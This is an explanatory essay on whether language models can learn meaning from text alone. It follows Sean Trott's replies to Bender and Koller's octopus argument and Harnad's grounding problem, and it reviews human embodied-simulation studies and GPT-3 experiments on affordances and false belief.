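# Sean Trott on grounding and whether language models can learn meaning from text

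## The argument that text cannot teach meaning, and Trott's reply

Sean Trott is a cognitive scientist who studies how people understand language and tests theories about it using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Trott did a PhD at UC San Diego with Benjamin Bergen, a leading proponent of embodied simulation (the hypothesis that understanding language reuses the brain systems for perceiving and acting), and now directs the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab at Rutgers University–Newark. Much of the research rests on an idea that Trott's *How I started studying large language models* (2025) calls the distributional baseline. If a model trained only on text behaves like people on some task, then text is enough, in principle, to produce that behaviour, although people may also rely on more than text.

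Performing well doesn't show that a language model understands anything. A well-known argument holds that it can't, because nobody could learn what words mean from words alone.

### The dictionary and the language model

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how words get their meaning if they are defined only by other words. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each word the learner looks up is defined by more Chinese words, which the learner must look up in turn. With practice the learner might quickly recall which strings of characters go with which, and still have no idea that one of them stands for rain. To learn what the words mean, the learner has to connect some of them to something outside language, such as perception, action or the things they refer to. This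 connection is usually called "grounding".

A text-only language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. In an example from Trott's *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022), "salt and pepper" should be more probable than "salt and computer". The simplest models just count how often each word occurs, and slightly better ones take account of the previous word or two. Modern ones are neural networks, whose training the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors for the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's numbers to make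 that token more probable in that context.

After enough rounds of this, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and this kind of learning is still called distributional learning. A network can learn from text that "coconut" is used somewhat like "mango" without ever encountering an actual coconut.

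### The octopus

The best-known case against such models is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, and they focus on communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to get across or get done. They write the relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding, in their account, means getting from e to i.

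Conventional meaning lies between the two and stays constant across speakers and occasions. They write it as a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and standing meanings. A listener needs C and also has to guess a fair amount about the speaker. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to work out that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside the coat. The intent may also concern something that isn't physical, such as a bank account or an imaginary world, as long as it concerns something other than the words.

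They claim that text alone doesn't carry enough signal to learn M or C, and illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and after listening for a long time it can predict B's reply to nearly anything A sends. O also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. But O could not pick out the coconut from a row of actual objects.

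One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This may well work while A only wants to chat about the day, because such talk is mostly for company and O's replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what rope and coconuts are and can't try the catapult out, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is content. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O can't give a useful answer without knowing what sticks and bears are like, and A would notice the deception unless the bear killed A first. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

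The story contains two independent claims. In the catapult episode O succeeds, but Bender and Koller argue that this proves nothing, because A supplied all the meaning. In the bear episode O fails, which is a prediction about behaviour. Later models have weakened this prediction. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, and in their retelling the castaways may never catch the octopus. O had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a model has a large part of the internet, but Bender and Koller explicitly deny that the amount of text matters. They argue that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of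 messages and answers. That is true if O learns by memorising, but much less obviously true if it generalises.

The argument therefore depends on the catapult example. Two further thought experiments support it. In the first, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and, separately, on photographs that nothing links to the text is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller readily agree that these tests are unfair. Their point is that the training data lacks whatever would make them fair. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state which output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller grant that a learner equipped to recognise unit tests would have partial grounding. I think this is a larger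 concession than it looks, because a unit test is itself text.

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn by predicting strings. They exempt models that get photographs or other sensory data along with the text, models that learn from dialogue with some record of whether the communication worked, and even models trained on text in which people have labelled how one sentence relates to another. They allow that a pure text predictor still learns a useful "reflection" of meaning. They add that children don't learn from form alone, and cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television. But television supplies pictures as well as speech, so the result suggests that infants learn better from interaction than from passive exposure, and is only weak evidence about learning from text.

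### Trott's reply

Trott wrote his essay in 2022, the year Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that the company's dialogue model LaMDA was sentient. He addresses Bender and Koller's general claim but not their octopus thought experiment. Trott sorts opinion into two camps. Axiomatic rejection is the view that language models cannot understand because they lack something understanding requires, and Bender and Koller's abstract is the leading example. The duck test is the view that a system which behaves as if it understands probably does.

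Both views have drawbacks. Someone who holds that models can't understand, by definition, has to conclude that a comprehension test is a bad one if a model matches people on it. But researchers use many such tests to measure understanding in people, and they might have to discard those too. Bender and Koller come close to accepting this in one case. They write that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages ever translated as accurately as systems trained on paired translations, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic could try to keep the tests by saying that they measure one thing in people and another in machines, but would then have to explain how we can tell.

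Anyone applying the duck test has trouble knowing how many tests a model must pass and whether an average human score is enough. Trott and colleagues were finding at the time that GPT-3 was approaching human performance on the false belief task, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. This raised the question of whether GPT-3 has beliefs about beliefs. People are easy to fool, as the stock phrases of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA showed. A model can also pass for the wrong reasons. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a language model from 2018, did remarkably well on a test of argument comprehension by relying on verbal cues. When other researchers added negated versions of the test items to cancel out those cues, its score fell to chance.

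Trott considered ending the essay without taking a side but decided against it. Of the two extremes, Trott is "more of a duck tester at heart", because understanding can be a research topic only if some finding could count for or against it. This requirement is compatible with theory. Someone might hold that understanding a story requires a situation model, a non-linguistic mental representation of the state of affairs the story describes, yet accept that a language model might acquire one and test whether it has. People hold an axiomatic position, in Trott's sense, when they rule out that possibility before looking. A testable criterion also applies to people, since a person too might turn out to have a situation model or to lack one.

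Trott doesn't expect research on whether language models understand language to produce a yes or no answer. Understanding may come in several kinds, and a model may show some and not others, so Trott wants many tests of its different aspects. Trott also wants a definition of understanding that leaves out consciousness. Most people accept that a machine can work out the grammatical structure of a sentence without asking whether it feels anything, and Trott wants to treat understanding the same way. Trott allows that understanding and consciousness may turn out to be related, but argues that research on understanding can't wait for the problem of consciousness to be solved.

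This is also why Trott finds Bender and Koller more useful than the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room is the classic argument of this type. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but nobody inside does. Trott complains that Searle leaves it unclear what one could add to the room, or find in it, that would make it count as understanding Chinese. Bender and Koller at least give examples of what would contribute to grounding. For the same reason, the label "axiomatic rejection" arguably fits them only loosely. They rule out one kind of training data in advance, but they also expect a model trained on it to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which is the sort of commitment Trott asks for.

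Trott accepts a weaker sceptical claim, that a text-only model's score on a comprehension task shows how far the statistics of language suffice for that task. Trott calls this almost a tautology, and it is the same idea as the distributional baseline. It settles nothing about grounding, and Trott concedes that grounding may be a matter of how a system is built that doesn't show in its behaviour. A grounded model and an ungrounded one might answer every question alike, and one might still want to credit the grounded model with a deeper understanding. Trott thinks this objection is fair but wants sceptics to specify what grounding consists in, since otherwise they can keep changing what a model must do to qualify.

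### Can text give words a reference?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things called "grounding." Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to sensory and motor representations, relational grounding ties it to other words, and epistemic grounding ties it to entries in a store of facts. Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing. These four all connect representations to other representations, so none explains how a representation comes to be about the world. The fifth, referential grounding, is the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, and they think it is the one that matters. They call the puzzle of how a network's vectors could have referential grounding the Vector Grounding Problem.

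Their answer borrows from philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions. First, the state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. The second condition is needed because a representation can be mistaken, whereas smoke cannot. A standard example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection favoured them for detecting edges, so a cell that fires when no edge is there has misfired.

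They argue that language models can meet the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Those people were in contact with the world, and it influenced how they wrote. Even word order can reflect the world, as when a narrative lists events in the order they happened. This directly challenges the clean split between form and meaning that Bender and Koller start from. People also rely on indirect contact. Most have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through testimony, but their thoughts about uranium are still about uranium.

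They argue that the further training developers give chatbots can meet the history condition. People rank a model's answers by norms that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that would rank high. Since the truth of an answer about Paris depends on what Paris is like, on this account the internal states that survive training because they help produce true answers have acquired the function of tracking the world.

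The argument is clever, but it concedes more to Bender and Koller than it may seem to. Rankings for truth are a signal from outside the text, similar to the labelled data that Bender and Koller exempted, and the octopus never received such rankings. In a 2026 post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for models that only predict text. That case is strongest for games, where a model may come to track the position on the board because this helps it predict the next move. It is weaker for politics and weather, which don't have rules like those of a game.

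*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, also raises a more basic objection to the history condition. It argues that the further training directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and ratings, and not towards the world. A rater with a false belief, for example, will reward the wrong answer. Defenders can reply that raters' beliefs are mostly true, and that a state can keep its function despite some error. But where belief and fact differ, the training favours the belief, so it's hard to see why the state's function should be to track the fact.

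Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. To counter the intuition behind the octopus thought experiment, they offer another. Suppose implants recorded everything that millions of people ever saw, heard and did, and engineers trained a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its words would have rich links to sights and movements, but it would have only recordings to work from, just as a language model has only text. The two would differ in how much information about the world their data contains. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's internal states can be about things, not that language models understand. They set aside communicative intent, which is central to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

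### Harnad's answer

Harnad (2023) was unpersuaded, and replied to the paper's abstract in *Vector Grounding?* after skimming the rest and deciding that it was about something other than symbol grounding. For Harnad, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. Harnad and colleagues analysed dictionaries and found that around a thousand words are enough to define all the others, so most words don't need direct grounding. But those thousand can't get their meaning from definitions too, or the learner is back on what Harnad calls the "dictionary-go-round".

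This gives Harnad a reply to the uranium example, or at least to the similar case of a blind person who knows a good deal about colour from what sighted people say. In Harnad's view, blind people understand what others tell them because they have already grounded enough of the words in their own experience, not because they borrow the experience of the sighted. A language model has no grounded words to build on in this way. Harnad's *Language writ large* (2025) compares the model to a dictionary, whose words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote it, though a reader can learn a new word from either. Harnad admits to being puzzled that an ungrounded system can do so much, and suspects that regularities in language itself, visible only in enormous quantities of text, partly explain it.

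Trott asked Searle what would change the verdict. Harnad's answer is a robot that nobody could tell from a person over a lifetime, either by what it said or by what it did with things. Connecting a language model to a modest robot wouldn't be enough, and in *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025) Harnad compares that to a toddler with a dictionary. He disagrees with Trott about consciousness, holding that it feels like something to understand a sentence and that feeling may be a necessary part of cognition.

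Part of the disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is over a word. They ask whether a model's statements about coconuts are about coconuts, while Harnad asks whether the model could find one. A text-only model could make statements that are about coconuts without being able to find one. The remaining dispute is whether this is possible for a system that has never been able to find any object at all. The dictionary analysis can't settle this, because it shows how few words are enough to define the rest, but not how people learn what those few mean or whether they keep using their senses once they have learned it.

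## Evidence from people on whether understanding needs the senses

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott argues against axiomatic rejection that a text-only model's lack of senses and a body counts against it only if people need theirs to understand language. Sceptics hold models to a human standard, so it would be unfair to require something of a model that people don't need for understanding.

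### Embodied simulation, weak and strong

The leading proposal for what the senses contribute to understanding is embodied simulation. *Embodiment, simulation and meaning* (Bergen, 2015) traces the modern hypothesis to the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who wrote in 1874 that the concept of a bell consists of linked memories of how bells look, feel and sound. If the hypothesis is right, it would help with the symbol grounding problem, since words would lead to something like perceptions. A brain that can already perceive and act also wouldn't have to store what it knows about bells a second time in another format.

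Introspection also seems to support the view that understanding needs the senses. Trott quotes a passage from an earlier book by Bergen, which says that polar bears cover their muzzles with a paw when they creep up on seals, though apparently they don't. Most readers see at once that the paw would hide the bear's black nose against the white snow, although the passage never mentions either color. Many people report picturing the scene. But a reader could also work this out from remembered facts without picturing anything, so introspection is weak evidence.

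The weak version of the hypothesis is that simulation happens during comprehension at least some of the time, while the strong version is that comprehension requires simulation. If only the weak version is true, simulation might be a by-product that doesn't help people understand, like a car's exhaust. Only the strong version gives a sceptic grounds for concluding that a model that can't simulate can't understand language.

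Bergen writes that none of the simulation approaches treats simulation as necessary or sufficient for all meaning, and that its function, if it has one, is still open. So the argument against language models needs a stronger claim than Bergen, a leading proponent of embodied simulation, makes. Trott also mentions a position in between, on which children need simulation to understand language and adults later replace it with something more efficient. That would still raise a difficulty for text-only models, which also have to learn the language.

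### The nail in the wall

Much of the evidence that simulation happens comes from the sentence-picture task. A participant reads "He hammered the nail into the wall," sees a picture of a horizontal or vertical nail, and says whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. The correct answer is yes for either orientation. Other participants read that he hammered the nail into the floor, so for them the vertical nail is the match. On filler trials, the picture shows something unrelated and the answer is no. If people are slower to say yes when the orientation doesn't match, they must have had in mind some information about orientation that the sentence never stated.

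In the original experiment, from 2001, 40 people took an average of 838 milliseconds to respond when the picture matched the sentence and 882 when it didn't. *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) reported two online replications, with 164 and 172 people, which found smaller differences of 33 and 38 milliseconds. The two replications for shape found larger differences of 57 and 70 milliseconds. In the shape experiments, people are quicker to recognise an eagle with its wings spread after reading about an eagle in the sky, and one with its wings folded after reading about an eagle in a nest.

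Two earlier studies had found that people responded faster when the colour did not match the sentence, whereas Zwaan and Pecher found that people responded faster when it did. Zwaan and Pecher and the author of the earlier studies all took their results as support for simulation. If the theory can count either result as support, then neither result is much of a test of it.

The orientation effect is now in more serious doubt. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people, using an analysis fixed in advance, and found no compelling evidence that matching orientation helps. Smaller studies had found the effect, including *Does Object Size Matter with Regard to the Mental Simulation* (Chen, de Koning and Zwaan, 2020), and Trott had replicated an earlier result for shape and orientation together. Still, the nail example now illustrates the method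 better than it supports simulation, and the case for the weak version has to rely more on shape.

Even a reliable mismatch effect can't show that people needed to simulate the nail to understand the sentence. They might understand it first and picture it afterwards, or picture it only because they keep seeing pictures during the experiment. Bergen addresses the second possibility by citing a study in which people listened to stories in front of a blank screen, believing that the eye-tracker was off. Their eyes still tended to move in the direction of the motion in the story. But he also cites evidence that people simulate more visual detail when they expect to compare a sentence with a picture, which suggests that much of the detail is optional.

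Brain imaging has the same limitation. In a 2004 study that Trott describes, reading "kick", "pick" or "lick" produced brain activity similar to that of moving the foot, hand or tongue. Both the strong and weak versions predict this result.

### Interfering with the brain and body

To test the strong version, researchers study people with existing brain damage to see whether disruption to part of the sensory or motor system causes trouble with the matching words. Neininger and Pulvermüller (2003), in *Word-category specific deficits after lesions in the right hemisphere*, tested twelve patients with damage to the right frontal lobe and weakness on the left side of the body, and six with damage further back in the right hemisphere, in areas involved in vision. A comparison group had no damage to the cortex. Everyone did a lexical decision task, deciding as fast as possible whether a string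 of letters was a word. According to Trott, the patients with motor problems were less accurate on action verbs, and those with visual problems were less accurate on nouns for things with a strong visual character. The comparison group showed neither deficit.

Because each group had trouble with a different kind of word, a general difficulty with language or attention can't easily explain the result. But the groups were small and not randomly assigned. Talking Brains (2008), a blog about the neuroscience of language, called the finding "reasonably impressive" but "not exactly air tight". It also noted that none of the patients had aphasia, the loss of language that brain damage can cause. The damage made certain words harder to recognise, which is a weaker effect than making them impossible to understand. In later studies, some patients with damage to the motor system had no trouble with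 action verbs.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids the problem of assignment, because the researchers choose which area to target. A magnetic pulse at the scalp briefly changes the activity of the cortex underneath. In *Functional links between motor and language systems*, Pulvermüller, Hauk and colleagues (2005) stimulated the arm or leg area of the left motor cortex while people judged whether strings of letters, such as "pick" and "kick", were real words. When the pulse went to the arm area, people recognised arm words faster than leg words, and when it went to the leg area, the order reversed. Trott puts the difference at about 50 milliseconds and adds that sham stimulation had no effect.

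Trott thinks this result is hard to reconcile with the view that simulation is only a by-product, since a change in the motor cortex changed how quickly people recognised words. But a separate Talking Brains post gives another explanation. Suppose one group of cells holds the meaning of "kick", another controls the movement, and the two are connected. A pulse to the movement cells could spread to the meaning cells and help them activate sooner. People would then respond faster to "kick" even if they never use the movement cells to understand it.

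The direction of the effect fits this explanation fairly well. If the pulse had disrupted something comprehension needs, people should have done worse on arm words when it hit the arm area, but those words had the advantage. Stimulating the right hemisphere didn't produce the effect either. Trott finds that unsurprising, since most people process language mainly on the left, but it makes the earlier lesion result more puzzling, because all of those patients had damage on the right. In a later experiment, reported in Neuroscience News' *Motor Cortex Contributes to Word Comprehension*, researchers applied repeated pulses to the motor cortex of 28 volunteers and concluded that this area contributes to comprehension, which is a weaker claim than saying it is necessary.

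Keeping the hands or feet busy is a simpler way to occupy the motor system. In 2013 Zubaida Shebani and Friedemann Pulvermüller asked people to tap rhythmically with their hands or their feet while remembering a set of action words. Tapping with the hands mainly hurt memory for arm words, and tapping with the feet mainly hurt memory for leg words. This comes closer to supporting the strong version, because the interference made people worse at the task. However, the task measured memory for the words, which isn't quite the same as understanding them. *No specific role for the manual motor system in processing the meanings* raises a further doubt. If tapping and word meaning compete for the same brain circuits, the words should disrupt the tapping as well. Shebani and Pulvermüller apparently recorded how fast people moved, but they didn't report the results.

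Trott cites a 2022 study that tried and failed to replicate the tapping result. He also cites a review from the same year that used p-curve analysis, which looks at the p-values of the significant results in a body of research. Well-powered studies of a real effect mostly produce very small p-values, so a cluster just under the usual threshold of 0.05 is a reason to doubt the findings. The review found that many of the positive studies had too little statistical power and that null results had tended to go unpublished.

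The direction of these effects is also a problem for the theory. Shebani and Pulvermüller (2018), in *Flexibility in Language Action Interaction*, acknowledge that motor system activity sometimes helps with action words and sometimes interferes, and that this still needs explaining. Bergen suggests that people slow down when they use the same circuits for two different things at once, and speed up when a matching picture or movement comes shortly after the sentence. This rule is sensible and accounts for the tapping study, but it is less clear what it predicts for a magnetic pulse, which is neither a picture nor a movement.

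### Abstract words, blindness and aphantasia

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott looks for things that people understand but seem unable to simulate, because weak evidence that people need simulation doesn't show that they can understand without it. Few researchers have run experiments to find such things, partly because there is no agreed alternative theory of meaning to test. Trott calls the case for understanding without simulation "a loose collection of observations".

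Abstract words are the most familiar example. It is easy to imagine simulating "Bob kicked you the ball", but much harder to say what one would simulate for "chance", "irrelevant" or "maybe". Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter showed in 2018 that such words are common. A five-word utterance has a 73% chance of containing a word as abstract as "idea" and a 95% chance of containing one as abstract as "freedom". Experiments about concrete things such as nails and eagles therefore cover an unusual part of the language.

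Defenders of embodiment reply that people understand abstract things through metaphors drawn from concrete ones. English speakers talk about time as if it were space, as in "Christmas is fast approaching", and on this theory they also think about time using brain systems for space. There is some evidence for this. English and Dutch speakers call musical notes high or low, while Farsi speakers call them thin or thick, and Trott cites research suggesting that the two groups also think about pitch differently. Bergen reports that sentences like "He kicked the habit" activate the motor system in some brain imaging studies but not others, and that familiar metaphors activate it less than unfamiliar ones. This might mean that people simulate a metaphor when they first meet it but gradually stop, much as children might with language in general.

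Trott finds the metaphor theory promising and probably underrated, but doubts that it covers words like "fun" and "chance". Bergen describes another option, simulating a situation in which the concept applies. For "truth", the situation might be believing that a laptop is on the desk and then seeing it there. But nearly any concept comes up in some situation, so the proposal needs a way to determine which parts of the situation belong to the meaning.

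Metaphor also doesn't explain what blind people know about colour. Research going back to the 1980s has found that blind people's judgements of which colours are similar are often close to those of sighted people, though more variable. Philosophers such as John Locke had thought that someone blind from birth could not understand colour words. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people what colour various objects usually are, and how likely two examples of the same object are to have the same colour. Sighted participants agreed with one another more on the first question, but the two groups did equally well on the second. Both knew that two strawberries or two stop signs probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. They also gave similar reasons, appealing to nature for the fruit and to what people want or need for manufactured things.

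Blind participants could give sensible explanations even when they had the colour wrong. Some said that polar bears are black to absorb heat in the cold. They seem to have been reasoning about colour, since memorised phrases such as "white as a polar bear" wouldn't produce this explanation.

Kim and her colleague Marina Bedny think that blind people learn about colour largely from language, but fit what they hear into a causal theory of how things come to have their colours. They think this is where people differ from programs that only analyse text. So knowledge of colour may depend on a capacity for causal inference that the statistics of text don't supply, rather than on sight. Harnad thinks language models lack something else, and experiments on models can test Kim and Bedny's claim more directly than his.

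Emily Bender objected in an essay to comparing blind people with language models. Trott agrees that the two aren't comparable and uses the evidence only to question whether people need direct visual experience to understand visual words. A blind person can still touch a strawberry, taste it and talk about it with someone who is holding another. Harnad argued that such a person has already connected many words to experience and can build on those. Kim's results show only that people can do without one sense for one kind of knowledge. Whether anyone could do without all the senses is untested, because there are no such people to study.

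People with aphantasia can't form mental images at will, but they understand language well. This probably isn't decisive evidence against the strong version, because Bergen treats imagery as the conscious and deliberate counterpart of simulation, so someone could lack imagery and still simulate. Trott doesn't know of research showing whether people with aphantasia respond like others in tasks such as the one with the nail. If they showed no sign of simulation but still understood the sentences, that would be serious evidence against the strong version.

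### Two sources of meaning

Trott favours a hybrid account, in which people learn and represent meanings using both their senses and the statistics of language, and perhaps causal theories too. A more specific claim is that concrete words depend more on perception and abstract words more on language. Trott cites a 2018 study that gave a computer model both a large body of text and images from Google, and let it use either to predict which words people would judge similar. Its predictions were best for concrete words when it relied mostly on images, and for abstract words when it relied mostly on text.

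Vinaya, Trott and colleagues (2025), in *Words and Worlds Both*, looked for both sources in people. Students saw the name of a thing, such as "APPLE", followed by a property, such as "red", and pressed a button to say whether the thing had that property. The researchers recorded response times, and brain activity with scalp electrodes. They analysed about 6,400 correct responses from 18 people.

For each pair of words they calculated two distances. The distributional distance came from GloVe, a program that turns each word into a vector based on which words occur near it in text. The sensorimotor distance came from a survey in which people rated how much they experience each of nearly 40,000 words through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The six senses included the sense of the body's internal state. These ratings give each word a vector of eleven numbers. Both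 distances between vectors A and B are calculated as 1 − (A·B)/(‖A‖‖B‖), which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

When the property was true, response times depended on language, rising by about 22 milliseconds for each standard deviation of distributional distance. Sensorimotor distance made no significant difference. When the property was false, people rejected it about 24 milliseconds faster for each standard deviation of distributional distance and about 27 milliseconds faster for each standard deviation of sensorimotor distance. For instance, "moan" is easier to reject as a property of thumbs than "opaque" is as a property of headlights, because people hear moaning and do it with their mouths, whereas headlights and opaqueness are both visual.

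The brain recordings showed both influences even when the property was true. From 300 milliseconds after the property word appeared, a statistical model that included both distances fitted the data clearly better than one with either alone, after a penalty for the extra complexity. The recordings gave only limited support to the prediction of some hybrid theories that word associations come first and simulation follows. Distributional distance did have an effect in the first 100 milliseconds when the property was false. Previous studies have not found effects of context that early, and Vinaya and colleagues advise caution about the result.

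These results support the general idea of a hybrid better than the specific claim about concrete and abstract words, because the analysis covered only properties people can see, hear or touch. The two measures also overlap. People write that lemons are yellow because lemons are yellow, so a distance calculated from text may reflect sensory knowledge, as the paper points out. A measure can also predict brain activity even if the brain doesn't need the information it captures. The paper also cites brain scans showing that some regions hold knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while another holds it in both sighted and blind people. This suggests that sighted people may store some of the same knowledge twice, which would weaken Bergen's argument from economy.

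Trott suggests that if people do have two sources, their understanding may be more robust because one can fill in when the other is misleading or missing. On this view, a text-only model has just one source, so it could have some understanding and still fail in odd places where a person wouldn't.

Trott concludes in these posts that simulation happens, but that the evidence that comprehension needs it is "fairly weak". Comprehension could still need simulation, and defenders of that view can fairly ask what meaning is if it isn't connected to experience. But Trott thinks that, for now, anyone who argues that language models can't understand because they can't simulate has to rely more on introspection and theoretical arguments like the symbol grounding problem than on experiments.

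## Experiments on models trained only on text

Someone who reads "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke" has to work out what broke, and some models trained only on text respond to such sentences much as people do. Anyone who thinks understanding needs the senses should expect a learner with only text to fail at tasks that depend on knowing the physical and social world. In *Language models and the ineffable* (2025), Trott says he expected this too, because he assumed that people interpret such sentences by drawing on their experience of things like rocks and vases.

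In these experiments, models trained only on text serve as Trott's distributional baseline. A model's success shows that text can be enough for a behaviour, but not that people produce it the same way. If a model fails, people may need something that text doesn't supply. But the model may also be too small, or it may lack something other than senses, such as innate concepts or somewhere to keep the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

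### A stricter comparison

Comparing average scores can be misleading. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave GPT-3 six tasks that measure how people reason about other minds. In one task, a speaker makes a remark such as "it's cold in here" when the heater is broken, and the participant says whether the remark is a request. It probably isn't a request if the speaker knows the heater is broken. GPT-3 classed every remark as a request, so it was right half the time. People were right only 62% of the time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, even though GPT-3's answers didn't depend on what the speaker knew.

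A stricter test asks whether the model's output can replace the experimental condition as a predictor of what people do. In the false belief task, for example, a character may or may not know that someone has moved an object. For each passage, the researchers record the proportion of people who say the character will look in the starting place, and then fit a regression:

proportion choosing start = β₀ + β₁ × (model's log-odds) + β₂ × (knowledge state)

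The log-odds are log[p(start)/p(end)], where p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities the model gives to the two places as the next word. The knowledge state is whether the character knows about the move. The researchers then fit the regression again without the last term. If the fit is worse without it, the character's knowledge affects people's answers in a way that the model's log-odds don't capture.

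This test is hard for a model to pass. A model's probabilities also depend on irrelevant things, such as how common a word is, so the experimental condition can still help explain people's responses after those probabilities are accounted for, even if text contains all the information that people use. A failure therefore shows a gap between people and a particular model, and the gap may be smaller for a better model.

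### Drying your feet with your glasses

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an environment makes possible for an animal. A chair makes sitting possible for a person but not for an elephant. People seem to learn many affordances without anyone describing them. Most people can tell that a golf club would chip ice off a windscreen better than a ham sandwich would, even though hardly anyone has tried using a sandwich.

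In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used affordances to argue that text isn't enough to learn meaning. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The researchers chose the objects using latent semantic analysis, an early program that estimates how related words are from the texts they occur in. On average, it scored possible objects like the shirt and impossible ones like the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People rated the possible ones as much more sensible, so they must have used information the program lacked.

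*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which Trott co-wrote, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 on the same 18 scenarios. The main measure was surprisal (−log₂ p), which is higher for words the model considers less probable. If a model distinguishes possible from impossible uses, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt". GPT-3 showed this difference (p = 0.003), but BERT and RoBERTa didn't. GPT-3 was by far the largest of the three and had the most training text. It was the original version, trained only to predict text, so the result is good evidence that text can produce some sensitivity to affordances.

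The researchers also recruited 142 students to rate how sensible the scenarios were, from 1 to 7, and kept the data from 123. People rated towels highest, then shirts, then glasses, whereas GPT-3's surprisal didn't reliably distinguish shirts from towels. When the researchers compared possible with impossible uses, GPT-3's best measure explained 13% of the variance in the ratings, and the condition (possible or impossible) explained 34%. Jones and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 accounts for about a third of the effect. This may be an overestimate, because GPT-3's measure and the condition may explain different parts of the variance. The test statistic for the condition was 45.7 on its own and still 36.8 after the researchers controlled for GPT-3's surprisal.

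*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) reports Glenberg's explanation that people simulate the scene, while models have only the statistics of text. Jones and colleagues think their results fit several other explanations equally well. But they cite a 2012 study that combined text statistics with people's ratings of perceptual features and reproduced the human order on the same scenarios (towels, then shirts, then glasses). Perceptual information would therefore help fill the gap, although more text might fill it too.

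GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the example of Erik's glasses. However, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found a related weakness in later language models, whose predictions didn't reliably distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones.

### Where Sean looks for the book

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022, final version 2023), Trott, Jones and colleagues asked whether exposure to language could teach someone to keep track of what other people believe. They wrote new passages that GPT-3 couldn't have seen in training. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket while Sean is either watching or out of the room. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the participant supplies the next word. Each of the 12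 stories had 16 versions, which varied the main character's knowledge, the final sentence and the order of the two places in the text.

GPT-3 gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of the 192 passages, while people were correct 82.7% of the time. GPT-3's log-odds changed reliably with what the character knew. But it clearly failed the regression test, because controlling for its log-odds barely reduced the strong effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers (χ² fell from 31.7 to 30.4).

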